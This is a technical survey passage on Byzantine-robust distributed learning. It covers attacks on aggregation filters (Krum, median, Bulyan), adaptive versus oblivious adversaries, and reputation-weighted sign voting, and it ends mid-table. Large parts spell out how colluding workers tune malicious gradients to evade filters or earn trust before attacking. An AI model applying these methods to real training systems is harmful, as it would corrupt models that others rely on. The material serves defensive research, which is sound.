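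The size of ε that an attack needs depends on the filter. A large ε defeats the median because it puts all the adversaries' values beyond the honest ones, on the wrong side. If f = 12 of 25 workers are adversaries, the median becomes whichever of the 13 honest values is furthest in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* proves that the median's expected value has the wrong sign if S is below 1/√12 = 0.29, whatever the shape of the noise. With normal noise, S only has to be below 1.67.

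Krum fails for a small ε. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three adversaries send −0.1. Each worker's score is the sum of the four smallest squared distances from its value to the other workers' values. Each adversary is at distance 0 from the other two adversaries and at distances 0.1 and 0.12 from the two nearest honest workers, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the worker that sent 0. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, −0.1, although both the average of the nine values (0.11) and their median (0.02) are positive.

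The adversaries succeed because they average out the noise before reversing the gradient. At ε = 0.1, their message's squared distance from an honest one is only about 1 + 1.2S² per coordinate. When S is below about 0.9, the reversed average is closer to the honest messages than they are to each other. A blind adversary's reversed gradient still contains noise and is always farther from the honest messages than they are from each other, with a squared distance of 2 + 4S² per coordinate.

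The paper's theorem for Krum covers much less than this, since at ε = 0.1 it requires more than 884 honest workers, while the experiments needed only 14. The experiments used CIFAR10 with 25 workers, started the attack after some normal training, and averaged each result over ten runs.

- With 11 adversaries, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10.
- With 12 adversaries, the median failed at ε = 0.1 and 10. Even at ε = 0, when the adversaries sent only zeros, training stalled.

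At ε = 0.1, averaging would have done much better than Krum. Averaging the gradients from the 14 honest workers and 11 adversaries gives (14 − 1.1)/25, or about half, of the honest gradient. Krum's update is a tenth the size of the honest gradient and points in the opposite direction.

These results explain why earlier tests were reassuring. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient "scaled to a large length", which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers with wrong labels in their training data. According to *Fall of Empires*, the resulting errors probably fall on both sides of the honest values and so hardly move the median.

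The attack does not contradict the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues. They require the expected update to point downhill, but they prove this for Krum only when ‖g‖ > η√d·σ, where η depends on the numbers of workers and adversaries. This means the typical S across coordinates must exceed η. Their formula gives η = 7.2 with one adversary among 25 workers and η = 59 with 11. Larger batches raise S, but raising it from 1 to 7.2 takes a batch about 50 times as large. The theorem therefore guarantees little for noisy gradients, even with one adversary.

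Both experiments used the largest share of adversaries that each filter is supposed to tolerate, 44% and 48% of the workers. They show that the filters can fail within their stated limits, but not how well the filters work against fewer adversaries.

### Attacks tuned to a known rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested smaller groups, with 20% adversaries in most experiments. Instead of calculating a safe shift in advance, their adversaries run the server's rule themselves and look for the largest shift that works. Each sends

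ḡ + γ·u,

where ḡ is the average of the honest gradients and u is a harmful direction. For u, they try the reverse of ḡ scaled to length one, the negative of its signs, and the negative of the standard deviation of each coordinate. The last of these is Baruch and colleagues' shift with the sign changed and a better choice of size.

Ideally, the adversaries would choose both γ and u to move the server's update as far as possible from ḡ. That is too hard to compute, so they fix u and search for γ. They start with a large value and reduce it until it passes a test, then increase it again in ever smaller steps to find the limit. The test depends on the rule:

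- For Krum, the server must pick the malicious message.
- For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, all the malicious messages must be among those selected.
- For the median and the trimmed mean, there is no such threshold, and the adversaries choose the γ that moves the output farthest from ḡ.

If attackers do not know the aggregation rule, they can use a general limit on how far their message is from the honest ones. One version, Min-Sum, keeps the malicious message's total squared distance to all the honest messages no greater than the largest such total for any honest message.

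The results for CIFAR10 with 50 workers are below. The adversaries knew the honest gradients in all three attacks. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, and random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss from Fang and colleagues' attack | Loss from Baruch and colleagues' attack | Loss from the tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 43.6 |
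| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 33.8 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 40.9 |

(The paper's introduction attributes the loss of 45.6 points to adversaries that cannot see the honest gradients. Its detailed results attribute it to adversaries that can, and give 34.6 for those that know only the rule.)

The tuned attack reduced accuracy to chance with Krum and by more than half with every other filter. Corrupting 5% of the workers was enough to defeat Krum, even when those workers used only their own data.

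Baruch and colleagues' attack did much less damage to Krum here than in their own experiment, probably because the shift was smaller. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr calculated z from the number of adversaries, and with ten among 50 workers the preprint's formula gives about 0.47 instead of 1. On the Purchase dataset, the attack raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%. Krum normally updates the model with one worker's noisy gradient, but the adversaries were giving it an average of many gradients with a small shift. If the shift is too small, the attack may improve the model.

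The damage also depends on the direction of the attack. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, a shift in proportion to the standard deviations lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while the reversed gradient lowered it by only 14.2. The adversaries cannot observe what another direction would have done in the real run, so they compare directions in a smaller simulation. To prepare for 20 adversaries among 100 workers, for example, they simulate training with 20 honest workers and four adversaries on their own data. In the tests, the direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the real run.

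No filter was best on every dataset. Adaptive federated averaging discards messages whose angle to a weighted average of all messages is unusual. Under the tuned attack, it lost only 3.4 points on Purchase and 2.5 on handwritten digits, where the median lost 4.4, but it lost 47.0 on CIFAR10, more than any other rule in the table. A defence that looks safe on an easy dataset may therefore still fail on a harder one.

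More elaborate filters can also fail against crude attacks. Fang and colleagues proposed scoring each message by running a filter with and without it and comparing the resulting models on test data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated this with arbitrarily large messages. The filter removes all the huge messages in each run, so the two models are nearly the same and no malicious message gets a bad score. The server then accepts some of them. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 10.5%.

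### Where filters stand now

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr drew the lesson that distance is the wrong thing to measure and proposed a filter, called divide-and-conquer, that looks for a shared direction. The server picks a random sample of coordinates and finds the direction in which the messages vary most. It then gives each message the score

sᵢ = ⟨gᵢ − ḡ, v⟩²,

where v is that direction and ḡ is now the average of all the messages. It removes the messages with the highest scores and repeats this with new samples of coordinates. Finally, it averages the messages that survived every round.

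This works well against colluders that send identical messages. Suppose ten of 50 workers shift each of 10,000 sampled coordinates by one standard deviation. Their distances look like those of honest workers, but the variance along the line from their message to the honest average is about 1,600 times that of a single coordinate. Noise alone would produce about 230 times that of a single coordinate in the most variable direction.

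On CIFAR10, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 points with this filter, compared with 36.8 with the best earlier filter. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed that attack specifically against their own defence, which makes the result more convincing. On a handwriting dataset where each worker had a different person's writing, the filter was clearly better than earlier ones only when the adversaries could not see the honest gradients. The server also has to decide in advance how many messages to remove.

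Newer attacks, such as the one that Mouri and colleagues published in 2026, continue to get past filters. Older filters remain in use as points of comparison, and *Bulyan* still has a good reputation. According to *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes a newer defence, Bulyan significantly reduces the effect of Byzantine attacks. It does so when an attacker submits a huge value on one coordinate, which it was designed to stop, but it is much less effective against the attacks by Baruch and colleagues and by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

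The theory has improved more steadily. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changed how many distant messages Multi-Krum ignores and so raised its limit from just under (M − 2)/2 adversaries to just under M/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved a bound for a similar version of Krum. The squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most

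κ = 6(1 + f/(M − 2f))

times the mean squared distance of the honest messages from that average. Bareilles and colleagues were still working on the best way to define and measure the robustness of Multi-Krum in 2026.

With 11 adversaries among 25 workers, κ is 28, so the output is at most 5.3 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest message. The typical S therefore has to exceed about 5.3 to guarantee that the update points in roughly the right direction, whereas Blanchard and colleagues' theorem requires 59. With one adversary, the threshold is 2.5 instead of the theorem's 7.2. In the small network that Bernstein and colleagues measured, S was below 1.15 on every coordinate for most of training.

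## How much observing the honest gradients adds

An omniscient adversary knows the distribution from which honest workers draw their gradients, whose mean is the true gradient, and also sees the gradients they send in the current round. On the first coordinate of the earlier example, it knows that honest estimates scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it sees that the five workers drew 0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. In robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, an adversary is called oblivious if it knows only the distribution and adaptive if it also sees the draws.

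A server can hide the honest workers' messages, for example by encrypting them, but it can't easily keep Byzantine workers from estimating the true gradient if they have the current model and their own data. How much hiding the messages helps depends on whether an attack needs the messages themselves or only an estimate of the true gradient.

### Huber's contamination and strong contamination

In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each sample comes from the honest distribution D with probability 1 − α and otherwise from a distribution E that the adversary chooses. The server receives independent draws from the mixture

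(1 − α)D + αE.

In Huber's model, the adversary may know the honest distribution D, but it must fix the contaminating distribution E before anyone draws a sample. In strong contamination, all the samples start as honest draws. The adversary inspects them and replaces a fraction α of them, chosen freely, with any values it likes. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists two advantages that this adversary has over Huber's: it sees the samples, and it can remove honest ones as well as add false ones.

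A sign vote shows which advantage matters. Take 27 votes, about four of them corrupt, with honest votes correct 60% of the time. Huber's adversary adds wrong votes without seeing the honest ones. The strong adversary looks at 27 honest votes and turns four correct ones into wrong ones. Two other adversaries have one advantage each. One sees 23 honest votes and adds four wrong ones. The other sees nothing but can shift the honest distribution itself, which lowers every vote's chance of being correct by 4/27, from 60% to 45%. The vote fails this often:

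| | Adversary commits before the votes | Adversary sees the votes first |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wrong votes to honest ones | 45% | 44% |
| Turns correct votes into wrong ones | 69% | 69% |

Seeing the votes doesn't help the adversary. The 45% is slightly higher only because the number of wrong votes in Huber's model varies around four. Overwriting correct votes helps a lot. With many workers, the vote tolerates a fraction 1 − 1/(2p) of added wrong votes, or 16.7% here, but only p − 1/2, or 10%, if the adversary can overwrite correct ones.

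Distributed training usually resembles the first row, because the attacker controls certain workers before any worker computes a gradient, and their votes are counted along with the honest ones. To get the effect of the second row, the attacker would have to see how every worker was about to vote and then take over some that were about to vote correctly.

### Why an oblivious adversary is not blind

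The oblivious adversary in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) knows both the underlying distribution and the algorithm that will process the samples. In training, such an adversary may know the aggregation rule and the true gradient, which a blind worker does not know.

Huber's model includes both of the main attacks on the majority vote. If E is the mirror image of D, the adversaries are blind inverters, and the vote tolerates any fraction of them below one half. If E always produces the wrong sign, the adversaries know the true gradient, and the limit drops to 1 − 1/(2p). Neither attack requires seeing any honest votes, so the whole gap between the two limits comes from knowing the true gradient. A proof that oblivious and adaptive adversaries are equally strong therefore doesn't show that a defence against blind workers also works against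 Byzantine ones.

### The equivalence theorem

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) asked whether an adversary gains power by seeing the samples. It clearly can against a particular algorithm. Suppose an algorithm tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An adversary that can only bias the coin slightly barely changes how often the algorithm accepts. One that sees the tosses can decide the outcome by changing at most 50 of them. The harder question is whether a different algorithm could do the same job equally well against an adversary that sees the samples.

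Blanc and colleagues proved that it could if the adversary only adds samples, as in Huber's model, or if the algorithm uses only approximate averages of some bounded quantity over the samples. They conjectured that the same holds for every algorithm and every standard kind of corruption, and singled out adversaries that remove samples as the next case to settle.

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the general result, which they first released in 2024. Take any method that solves a task from k samples when an oblivious adversary corrupts them. Collect m samples instead, choose k of them at random, and run the same method on those. It then does almost exactly as well against the adaptive adversary that can make the same kind and amount of corruption. The number of samples to collect is

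m = O(k⁴(ln c)²/ε⁴),

where c is the number of values a corrupted sample can take, counting its original value, and ε is the largest change in the probability of any outcome.

The theorem compares each adaptive adversary with its oblivious counterpart, which is the other cell in the same row of the table. It therefore doesn't imply that strong contamination is equivalent to Huber's model.

Subsampling works because the adversary doesn't know which samples the method will use. In the coin example, it can still fix the number of heads among all m tosses, but not among the k that the algorithm examines. Proving that subsampling works in general is difficult because an adaptive adversary can produce samples that no oblivious one can. Blanc and Valiant give the example of an adversary that may change half of a set of fair coin tosses. It looks at which side came up more often and changes the rest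 to match. Any two tosses then agree, and they are heads half the time, which is impossible for independent draws from a single distribution.

An oblivious adversary can imitate this adaptive adversary by first choosing at random between "all heads" and "all tails". One of these choices must be at least as harmful as the random mixture, so the oblivious adversary can commit to that one. The main step of Blanc and Valiant's proof shows that, after subsampling, such a mixture can always closely imitate the adaptive adversary. To find the mixture, they fix the values of a small random group of samples, after which the samples within most small groups of the rest are nearly independent of each other.

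### Why some extra samples are necessary

Blanc and Valiant also showed that the larger sample is sometimes necessary. Their example is estimating how many values a distribution can take when all are equally likely. With a million possible values, repeats start to appear after roughly a thousand draws, which is enough for a rough estimate. An oblivious adversary that removes half of the distribution can't prevent repeats. An adaptive one that removes half of the samples can delete every repeat, and the estimate then takes on the order of a million draws. Seeing the samples can therefore square the number required, while by the theorem the fourth power is enough, apart from the other factors.

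The dependence on c is also partly unavoidable. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a task with infinitely many possible values. A learner can solve it when an oblivious adversary adds samples, but no number of samples is enough when the adversary is adaptive. They call the task "somewhat contrived". The result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the theorem's bound becomes infinite when c does.

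Canonne and colleagues found a gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries in a more natural problem. A tester receives noisy vectors with d coordinates and must decide whether their mean is zero or has length at least r. When d is very large and a fraction α of the samples are corrupt, the tester needs about dα³/r⁴ samples against an oblivious adversary and dα²/r⁴ against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 1% of the samples are corrupt, the tester needs about a hundred times as many samples against the adaptive adversary.

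The difference comes from knowing the direction of the honest noise. A vector fixed in advance is almost at right angles to the sum of that noise, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.001 when d is a million. An adversary that sees the samples can align its vectors with the sum, or against it, without making them unusually long. This advantage may not matter much in practice, because the tester that exploits an adversary's obliviousness is too slow to run, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that no fast tester can match it. They also note that the gap is absent for estimating the mean, which is closer to what an aggregation rule does.

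### Applying the result to majority voting

The theorem isn't needed for the vote, because voting against the true sign does the most damage in a round whatever the honest votes are. Mengoli and colleagues let their adversaries observe every honest gradient, but the strongest attack the paper identifies doesn't use those observations.

The theorem would also be useless at this scale. For 27 votes and ε = 0.1, its formula gives about 2.6 billion workers, if the unstated constant is 1. The earlier bound for adversaries that only add samples gives about 37 million. Subsampling would make a small vote fail more often. With honest workers that are right 60% of the time, a vote among 27 fails 14% of the time, but a vote among five of them chosen at random fails 32%.

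A result in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) is a closer match. The paper studies the best possible test between two fixed distributions, such as a test of whether a gradient's sign is plus or minus. Up to constant factors in the number of samples, an adaptive adversary that corrupts a fraction α of the samples is at least as strong as an oblivious one that corrupts slightly less, and no stronger than an oblivious one that corrupts slightly more.

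They also found that a slight increase in corruption can greatly increase the number of samples required. The vote behaves similarly near its limit. At p = 0.6, raising the share of omniscient adversaries from 15% to 16% means the vote needs about six times as many workers to remain equally reliable.

### When seeing the gradients does help

An adversary that doesn't know the true gradient can use the honest ones to estimate it. Suppose nine of 27 workers are adversaries, p is 0.6 and the noise is normal. One adversary finds the true sign 60% of the time from its own gradient. If all nine average their gradients, they find it 78% of the time, and if they also see the 18 honest gradients, 91% of the time. Hiding the honest messages would therefore make these adversaries less accurate, but they could still estimate the sign fairly well from their own gradients.

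Averaging gives the adversary another reason to observe the other gradients, because it must see them to cancel them exactly. On the coordinate with a true gradient of 0.5, one adversary among five workers, knowing only this value, can send −2 to cancel the expected sum of the other four. The average is then zero plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the parameter moves randomly instead of staying fixed. But knowing the true gradient is enough to push the parameter in the wrong direction, because the adversary can send a larger negative value that outweighs the noise.

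For filters, the value of observing the honest gradients is somewhere in between. Against the coordinate-wise median, an adversary that knows the true sign can do no better than send a huge value on the wrong side, whatever the honest values are. A tuned attack on Krum or Bulyan is easier if the adversary can run the rule on the real messages. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's adversaries did less damage when they couldn't see the honest gradients, but they also had to estimate the honest mean from their own data in that case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing the messages.

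### Many rounds, different data

The equivalence theorem applies to a single batch of independent samples, but in training, each round's gradients depend on the model that earlier rounds produced. Chen and colleagues consider this a key difficulty, because Byzantine workers can create arbitrary dependence between rounds. An adversary that sees no gradients in the current round might still base its message on what it saw in earlier ones. Blanc and colleagues treat this as a different kind of adaptivity, which their results don't cover.

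*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) uses such an adversary in a proof about how much one training example can affect the final model. The Byzantine worker chooses between two messages according to whether any gradient it has observed has reached a threshold, so a single unusual example can change the worker's behaviour for the rest of training.

Seeing the honest votes could also help adversaries avoid suspicion. Suppose nine of 27 workers are adversaries who know the true sign, and each honest worker votes correctly with probability p = 0.6. If the adversaries can't see the honest votes, all nine have to vote wrongly every round to do the most damage. Seeing the votes lets them make the vote fail just as often while casting only as many wrong votes as they need, and none when they would lose anyway. They then cast 5.8 wrong votes per round on average, so each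 is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 40% for an honest worker. This could matter if the server keeps a record of how workers vote across rounds, but otherwise it gains them nothing.

The theorem also assumes that all honest samples come from one distribution. Blanchard and colleagues assume the same of honest gradients, but this assumption fails when phones or hospitals hold different kinds of data. A random subsample might then leave out the only workers with a certain kind of example. The argument about a single round of voting still applies because it holds for any honest votes.

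## Weighting workers by their record

The averages, votes and filters described so far treat each round separately. A server that keeps a record of earlier rounds can learn which workers tend to be wrong and reverse their votes. If an inverter's votes are wrong 84% of the time, reversing them makes them as accurate as an honest worker's votes at S = 1.

### Reversing an inverter's vote

In *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, Park and Lee treat each worker as a noisy channel whose input is the true sign of a coordinate and whose output is the worker's vote. The vote is wrong with probability q. If an honest worker votes correctly with probability p, then q is 1 − p for an honest worker and p for an inverter.

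Suppose the server knows every worker's q. A vote of plus is (1 − q)/q times as likely if the true sign is plus as if it is minus. If the workers' errors are independent, the server can multiply these ratios, or add up their logarithms, to find the likelier sign. The result is a weighted vote in which each worker has the weight

w = ln((1 − q)/q).

A worker that is wrong 16% of the time gets a weight of 1.7. One that is wrong 84% of the time gets −1.7, so the server reverses its votes. One that votes at random gets a weight of zero.

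On the first coordinate of the earlier example, the true sign is plus and the five workers' estimates have the signs + + − + +. If workers 4 and 5 invert theirs, the votes are + + − − −. With equal weights, minus wins three votes to two. With the weights above, the total is 1.7 × (1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1) = 5.1, so plus wins.

The table gives the chance of a correct result with three honest workers and two inverters, assuming normal noise.

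| | S = 1 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70% | 56% | 51% |
| Inverters excluded | 93% | 73% | 56% |
| Inverters' votes reversed | 97% | 77% | 57% |

Reversing the inverters' votes works as well as having five honest workers. Excluding the inverters, the more obvious response, wastes what they know.

The weights are also useful when every worker is honest. *SignSGD with Federated Voting* (2024) applies the same formula to workers with different batch sizes. In the first section's example, a worker with 1,024 examples would get a weight of 3.8, slightly more than the combined weight of two workers with 256 examples each.

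### Learning the weights

A real server doesn't know q, so Park and Lee estimate it from how often each worker has disagreed with the result of the vote. All weights start at 1. The server first counts disagreements over all coordinates together, for 50 rounds on handwritten digits, 100 on CIFAR10 and 500 on CIFAR100. It then keeps a separate estimate for each coordinate, averaged over all past rounds.

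With three honest workers, two inverters and S = 1 on every coordinate, one round is enough to tell the two groups apart. The honest workers disagree with the result 21% of the time and the inverters 56%, which gives weights of 1.3 and −0.2. From the second round on, the honest workers decide the result, and the estimates improve.

If S is 0.4 on every coordinate, the learning never starts. Each worker's own vote counts towards the result, so even an inverter usually agrees with the result when the vote is close. The honest workers disagree with it 30% of the time and the inverters 35%, which gives them weights of 0.85 and 0.61. Two inverters and an honest worker can still outvote the other two honest workers, by 2.1 to 1.7. Every result is therefore the same as with equal weights, and the estimates don't change. Comparing each worker with the vote of the others would remove this bias.

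Larger groups have less of this problem. By the same calculation, with six inverters among 15 workers, an S of 0.4 is enough to start the learning, but 0.1 isn't. The server therefore has to learn the weights early, while gradients are still clear. Park and Lee also found that accuracy suffered when they used equal weights throughout the first phase, and that ten rounds were too few.

### Random votes become the worst blind attack

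Park and Lee bound the probability that the weighted vote fails by

exp(−c · Σ ½(½ − q)·ln((1 − q)/q)),

where the sum runs over all workers and c is at most 1 and allows for errors in the weights. Replacing q with 1 − q changes the sign of both factors, so an inverter adds as much to the sum as an honest worker. A worker that flips half its signs at random has a q of ½ and adds nothing.

The exact failure rates for 15 workers, six of them adversaries, show the same pattern at S = 1. The last column is for a server that is given the right weights.

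| What the six adversaries do | Equal weights | Right weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Flip half their signs at random | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Invert every sign | 22% | 0.1% |

Full inversion is the worst blind attack when the server weights all workers equally, but it does no harm when the server uses the right weights. Random voting is then the worst attack, because it leaves the server with only nine useful workers.

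Park and Lee's tests support this. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and the 56-layer ResNet-56 on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with 15 workers and 64 examples per batch. As long as the inverters were a minority, accuracy with learned weights was almost the same as without an attack, while accuracy with an equal vote got much worse as their number grew. With nine inverters, training with learned weights failed, because the server then compares every worker with a result that is usually wrong. When the adversaries flipped half their signs at random, accuracy declined gradually, and both methods still learned with 12 such workers out of 15.

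The theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It assumes that every estimated weight is within a fixed ratio of the true one, which means the server has already identified the inverters. The tests also cover only blind adversaries. The attackers have no access to honest workers' data, the same workers attack throughout, and each follows one rule.

### Two other ways to score workers

A server with some data of its own doesn't need an honest majority. Regatti and colleagues give it 250 examples, from which it computes its own gradient a. In the faster of their two methods, each worker has a score R, which starts at zero and changes every round by

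R ← (1 − λ)R + λ⟨g, a⟩,

where g is the worker's message and λ is a small step size. The server then moves the parameters against the sum of all the messages, each multiplied by its sender's score. If a worker multiplies its gradient by k on average, its score tends towards k times the squared length of the true gradient. Its contribution to the update is then proportional to k², which is never negative.

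With eight workers, all inverters, this method reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR10 as with no attack. The convergence proof covers only bowl-shaped losses and adversaries that draw k from a fixed distribution.

The small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, however, are nearly at right angles to the true gradient, so they hardly affect the inner product, and the colluders' scores look like those of honest workers. When half the workers used this attack, the faster method failed on both digits and CIFAR10. The slower one, which tests each update on the server's data before applying it, lost some accuracy.

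Jin and colleagues weight workers by their voting record, without using extra data. Each worker starts with a credit of 1, and every round the server adds the fraction of coordinates on which the worker agreed with the result of the vote and subtracts the fraction on which it disagreed. The credit is the worker's weight in the next vote, but a negative credit counts as zero, so the server ignores the worker instead of reversing its vote. On CIFAR10, with 31 honest workers and five attackers, training failed when all votes had equal weight. With credits, accuracy was almost the same as without the attackers.

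### Excluding workers whose gradients drift

The safeguard method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues adds up each worker's gradients over many rounds. Sampling noise partly cancels, while a consistent bias accumulates. After t rounds, the squared distance between two honest workers' sums is about 2t per coordinate, in units of σ². It is 2t + 4S²t² between an honest worker and an inverter, as long as the true gradient keeps its direction. At S = 0.1, an inverter is 1% farther than an honest worker after one round and twice as far after 150.

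The server looks for a reference worker whose sum is close to the sums of more than half the workers. It excludes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference and averages the gradients of the rest. It compares the sums over two windows of different lengths, one and six passes through the data in the experiments.

In the test with four inverters among ten workers, the safeguard excluded all four within 150 rounds and reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 81.4% for plain averaging. By round 150, honest workers were at most 6.9 from the reference, while inverters could be more than 11 away. The safeguard also excluded all the workers that used Baruch and colleagues' shift, because the shift accumulates over many rounds even though it is invisible in one.

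Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove convergence for any fraction of adversaries below one half, even if they collude and choose their messages after seeing every honest gradient of the round. Their proof doesn't require the server to catch them. An adversary that stays within the limit for t rounds can push the model by a total amount that grows only as √t, like sampling noise, while the honest gradients' progress can grow as t. The number of rounds needed to reach a slope of ε is at most of the order of

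(α² + 1/M)(f₀ − f*)/ε⁴,

ignoring logarithms. With 40% adversaries among 100 workers, the first factor is 17 times what it would be without them. The theorem assumes that honest workers draw from the same data, that their noise is bounded and that no worker can change its identity.

Adversaries that stay within the limit can still do some harm. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had four workers multiply their gradients by −0.6, and the server detected none of them. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR10 and from 68.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR100. With a factor of −0.7, the server detected some of them in most runs, and the damage largely disappeared. This attack is blind apart from the choice of 0.6, which depends on the server's limit.

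### Earning a good record first

An adversary can also behave well until the server trusts it. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns of this weakness in reputation systems. In a sign vote, a worker can even track its own record, because the server broadcasts the result of every round.

Park and Lee didn't test such a worker, but the effect can be calculated. Suppose five workers are honest for 1,000 rounds at S = 1 and then two of them start to invert. Their old votes keep their weights high for about 700 rounds. During that time, the result is the same as with equal weights and is right 70% of the time instead of 97%. A shorter memory would reduce the delay but make the estimates noisier.

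Negative weights make the opposite trick possible. A worker that knows the true gradient could vote against it on every coordinate until its weight is about −3.5, twice the magnitude of an honest worker's. If it then starts voting correctly, the server reverses its votes and gives the resulting wrong votes double weight. Jin and colleagues' method is safe from this because it ignores workers with negative credit.

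Their credits can still build up. A worker that agrees with the result 60% of the time gains 0.2 per round, so after 100 rounds it has a credit of 21. If it then inverts its signs and agrees only 40% of the time, it keeps some influence for another 105 rounds.

The delay may be much longer in Regatti and colleagues' method. They shrink λ over time because inner products are mostly noise near a minimum and could ruin good scores. A smaller λ also protects the score of a worker that turns bad. With the schedule they used for the faster method on CIFAR10, and if the inner products stayed the same size, a worker that was honest for 1,000 steps could then invert its gradient for about 15,000 steps before its score reached zero.

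Other reputation systems show similar delays in tests. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), one participant turned malicious after 100 of 500 training rounds. Its reputation fell quickly but took until about round 260 to settle at the level of the other bad participants. In *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025), the reputations of 85 honest and 15 malicious participants grew equally until the eighth round. Some of the malicious participants later lost their reputation, then temporarily regained it.

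A reputation is also only as reliable as the test used to compute it. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), malicious participants planted backdoors, and participants held different kinds of data. One system still gave the malicious participants reputations of up to about 0.85. With Multi-Krum as the test, their reputations ended near zero.

The safeguard is harder to fool in this way because a good record doesn't give a worker extra weight. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a worker that was honest for half a pass through the data and then began the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Its distance from the reference soon grew much faster than an honest worker's, and the server quickly detected the worker.

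The windows are essential. An earlier filter, designed for bowl-shaped losses, added up gradients over the whole of training, so a worker could leave its allowed deviation unused and then use it all at once. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had four of ten workers multiply their gradients by −5 for five passes and behave honestly the rest of the time. The filter didn't catch them, and within two passes the parameters overflowed or accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, depending on when the attack began.

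Some adversaries attack only intermittently. *FLARE* (2025) includes participants that behave honestly 70% of the time and attack the other 30%. In Park and Lee's vote at S = 1, a worker that inverted its signs in 30% of rounds would be wrong 36% of the time overall. It would keep a positive weight of about 0.56, a third of an honest worker's, even in the rounds when it attacks.

### Misbehaving on a few coordinates

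A single score for the whole gradient can hide an attack on a small part of it. Under Jin and colleagues' rule, a worker that always votes wrongly on 5% of coordinates and honestly on the rest gains about 0.14 credit per round instead of 0.2. In Regatti and colleagues' method, a worker could flip the signs of the coordinates that make up a tenth of the gradient's squared length and keep 80% of its score.

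The safeguard measures distance over all coordinates together, so it has the weakness that Bulyan was designed to fix in Krum. Suppose the model has a million parameters, a window lasts 3,000 rounds, and the server excludes workers whose distance is more than 1.5 times the usual distance. An adversary could shift a single coordinate by about 29 standard deviations in every round without being excluded. With ten workers, this moves the average by 2.9 standard deviations, which is enough to control that parameter. The theorem still holds because it limits only the total error over all parameters.

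Park and Lee handle this better by making a separate estimate for each coordinate. A worker that consistently votes wrongly on one coordinate gets a negative weight there and keeps its positive weight elsewhere. But the estimates take longer to become accurate, because each worker casts only one vote per coordinate per round.

### Adversaries that know the answer

When all votes count equally, adversaries do the most damage by always voting against the true sign. This attack can backfire when the server learns a weight for each worker. If the honest workers win most votes, the server learns to reverse the adversaries' votes, and the reversed votes are always correct.

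If the adversaries usually win the vote, weighting workers by their record favors the adversaries over the honest workers. With nine omniscient adversaries among 27 workers and p = 0.6 for the honest ones, the equal vote in the first round is wrong 91% of the time. The adversaries therefore appear to be right 91% of the time and get a weight of 2.3. The honest workers agree with the result only 46% of the time and get a weight of −0.2, so the server reverses their votes from then on.

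Adversaries that also see the honest votes can make learned weights worse than equal ones when the honest workers are much more accurate. They vote against the true sign whenever that will win and otherwise join the majority. With nine adversaries among 27 workers and S = 1, a vote with equal weights would fail only 14% of the time. But the adversaries never disagree with the result, so their estimated error is zero and Park and Lee's formula gives them infinite weight. Even if the server never lets an estimate fall below 1%, each adversary gets a weight of 4.6. Their total weight of 41 exceeds that of all 18 honest workers, so they decide every coordinate from the second round on.

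## Making honest workers agree more closely

When honest workers often disagree, informed adversaries win the early votes, and a server that weights workers by their record can end up trusting the adversaries. Disagreement also hides small shifts from outlier filters. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) cites a limit from robust statistics that applies to every aggregation rule. If ρ² is the mean squared distance between two honest messages, adversaries who make up a fraction α of the workers can cause a squared error of at least about αρ². A better rule only brings the server closer to this limit. Lowering the limit requires bringing the honest messages closer together, which helps whatever the adversaries know.

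### Larger batches

A worker that processes four times as many examples halves its sampling noise, which doubles S. The table uses the third coordinate of the earlier example, where 256 examples give an S of 0.1. It assumes normal noise and uses the limit 1 − 1/(2p) for omniscient adversaries.

| Examples per batch | S | Sign accuracy p | Omniscient adversaries tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
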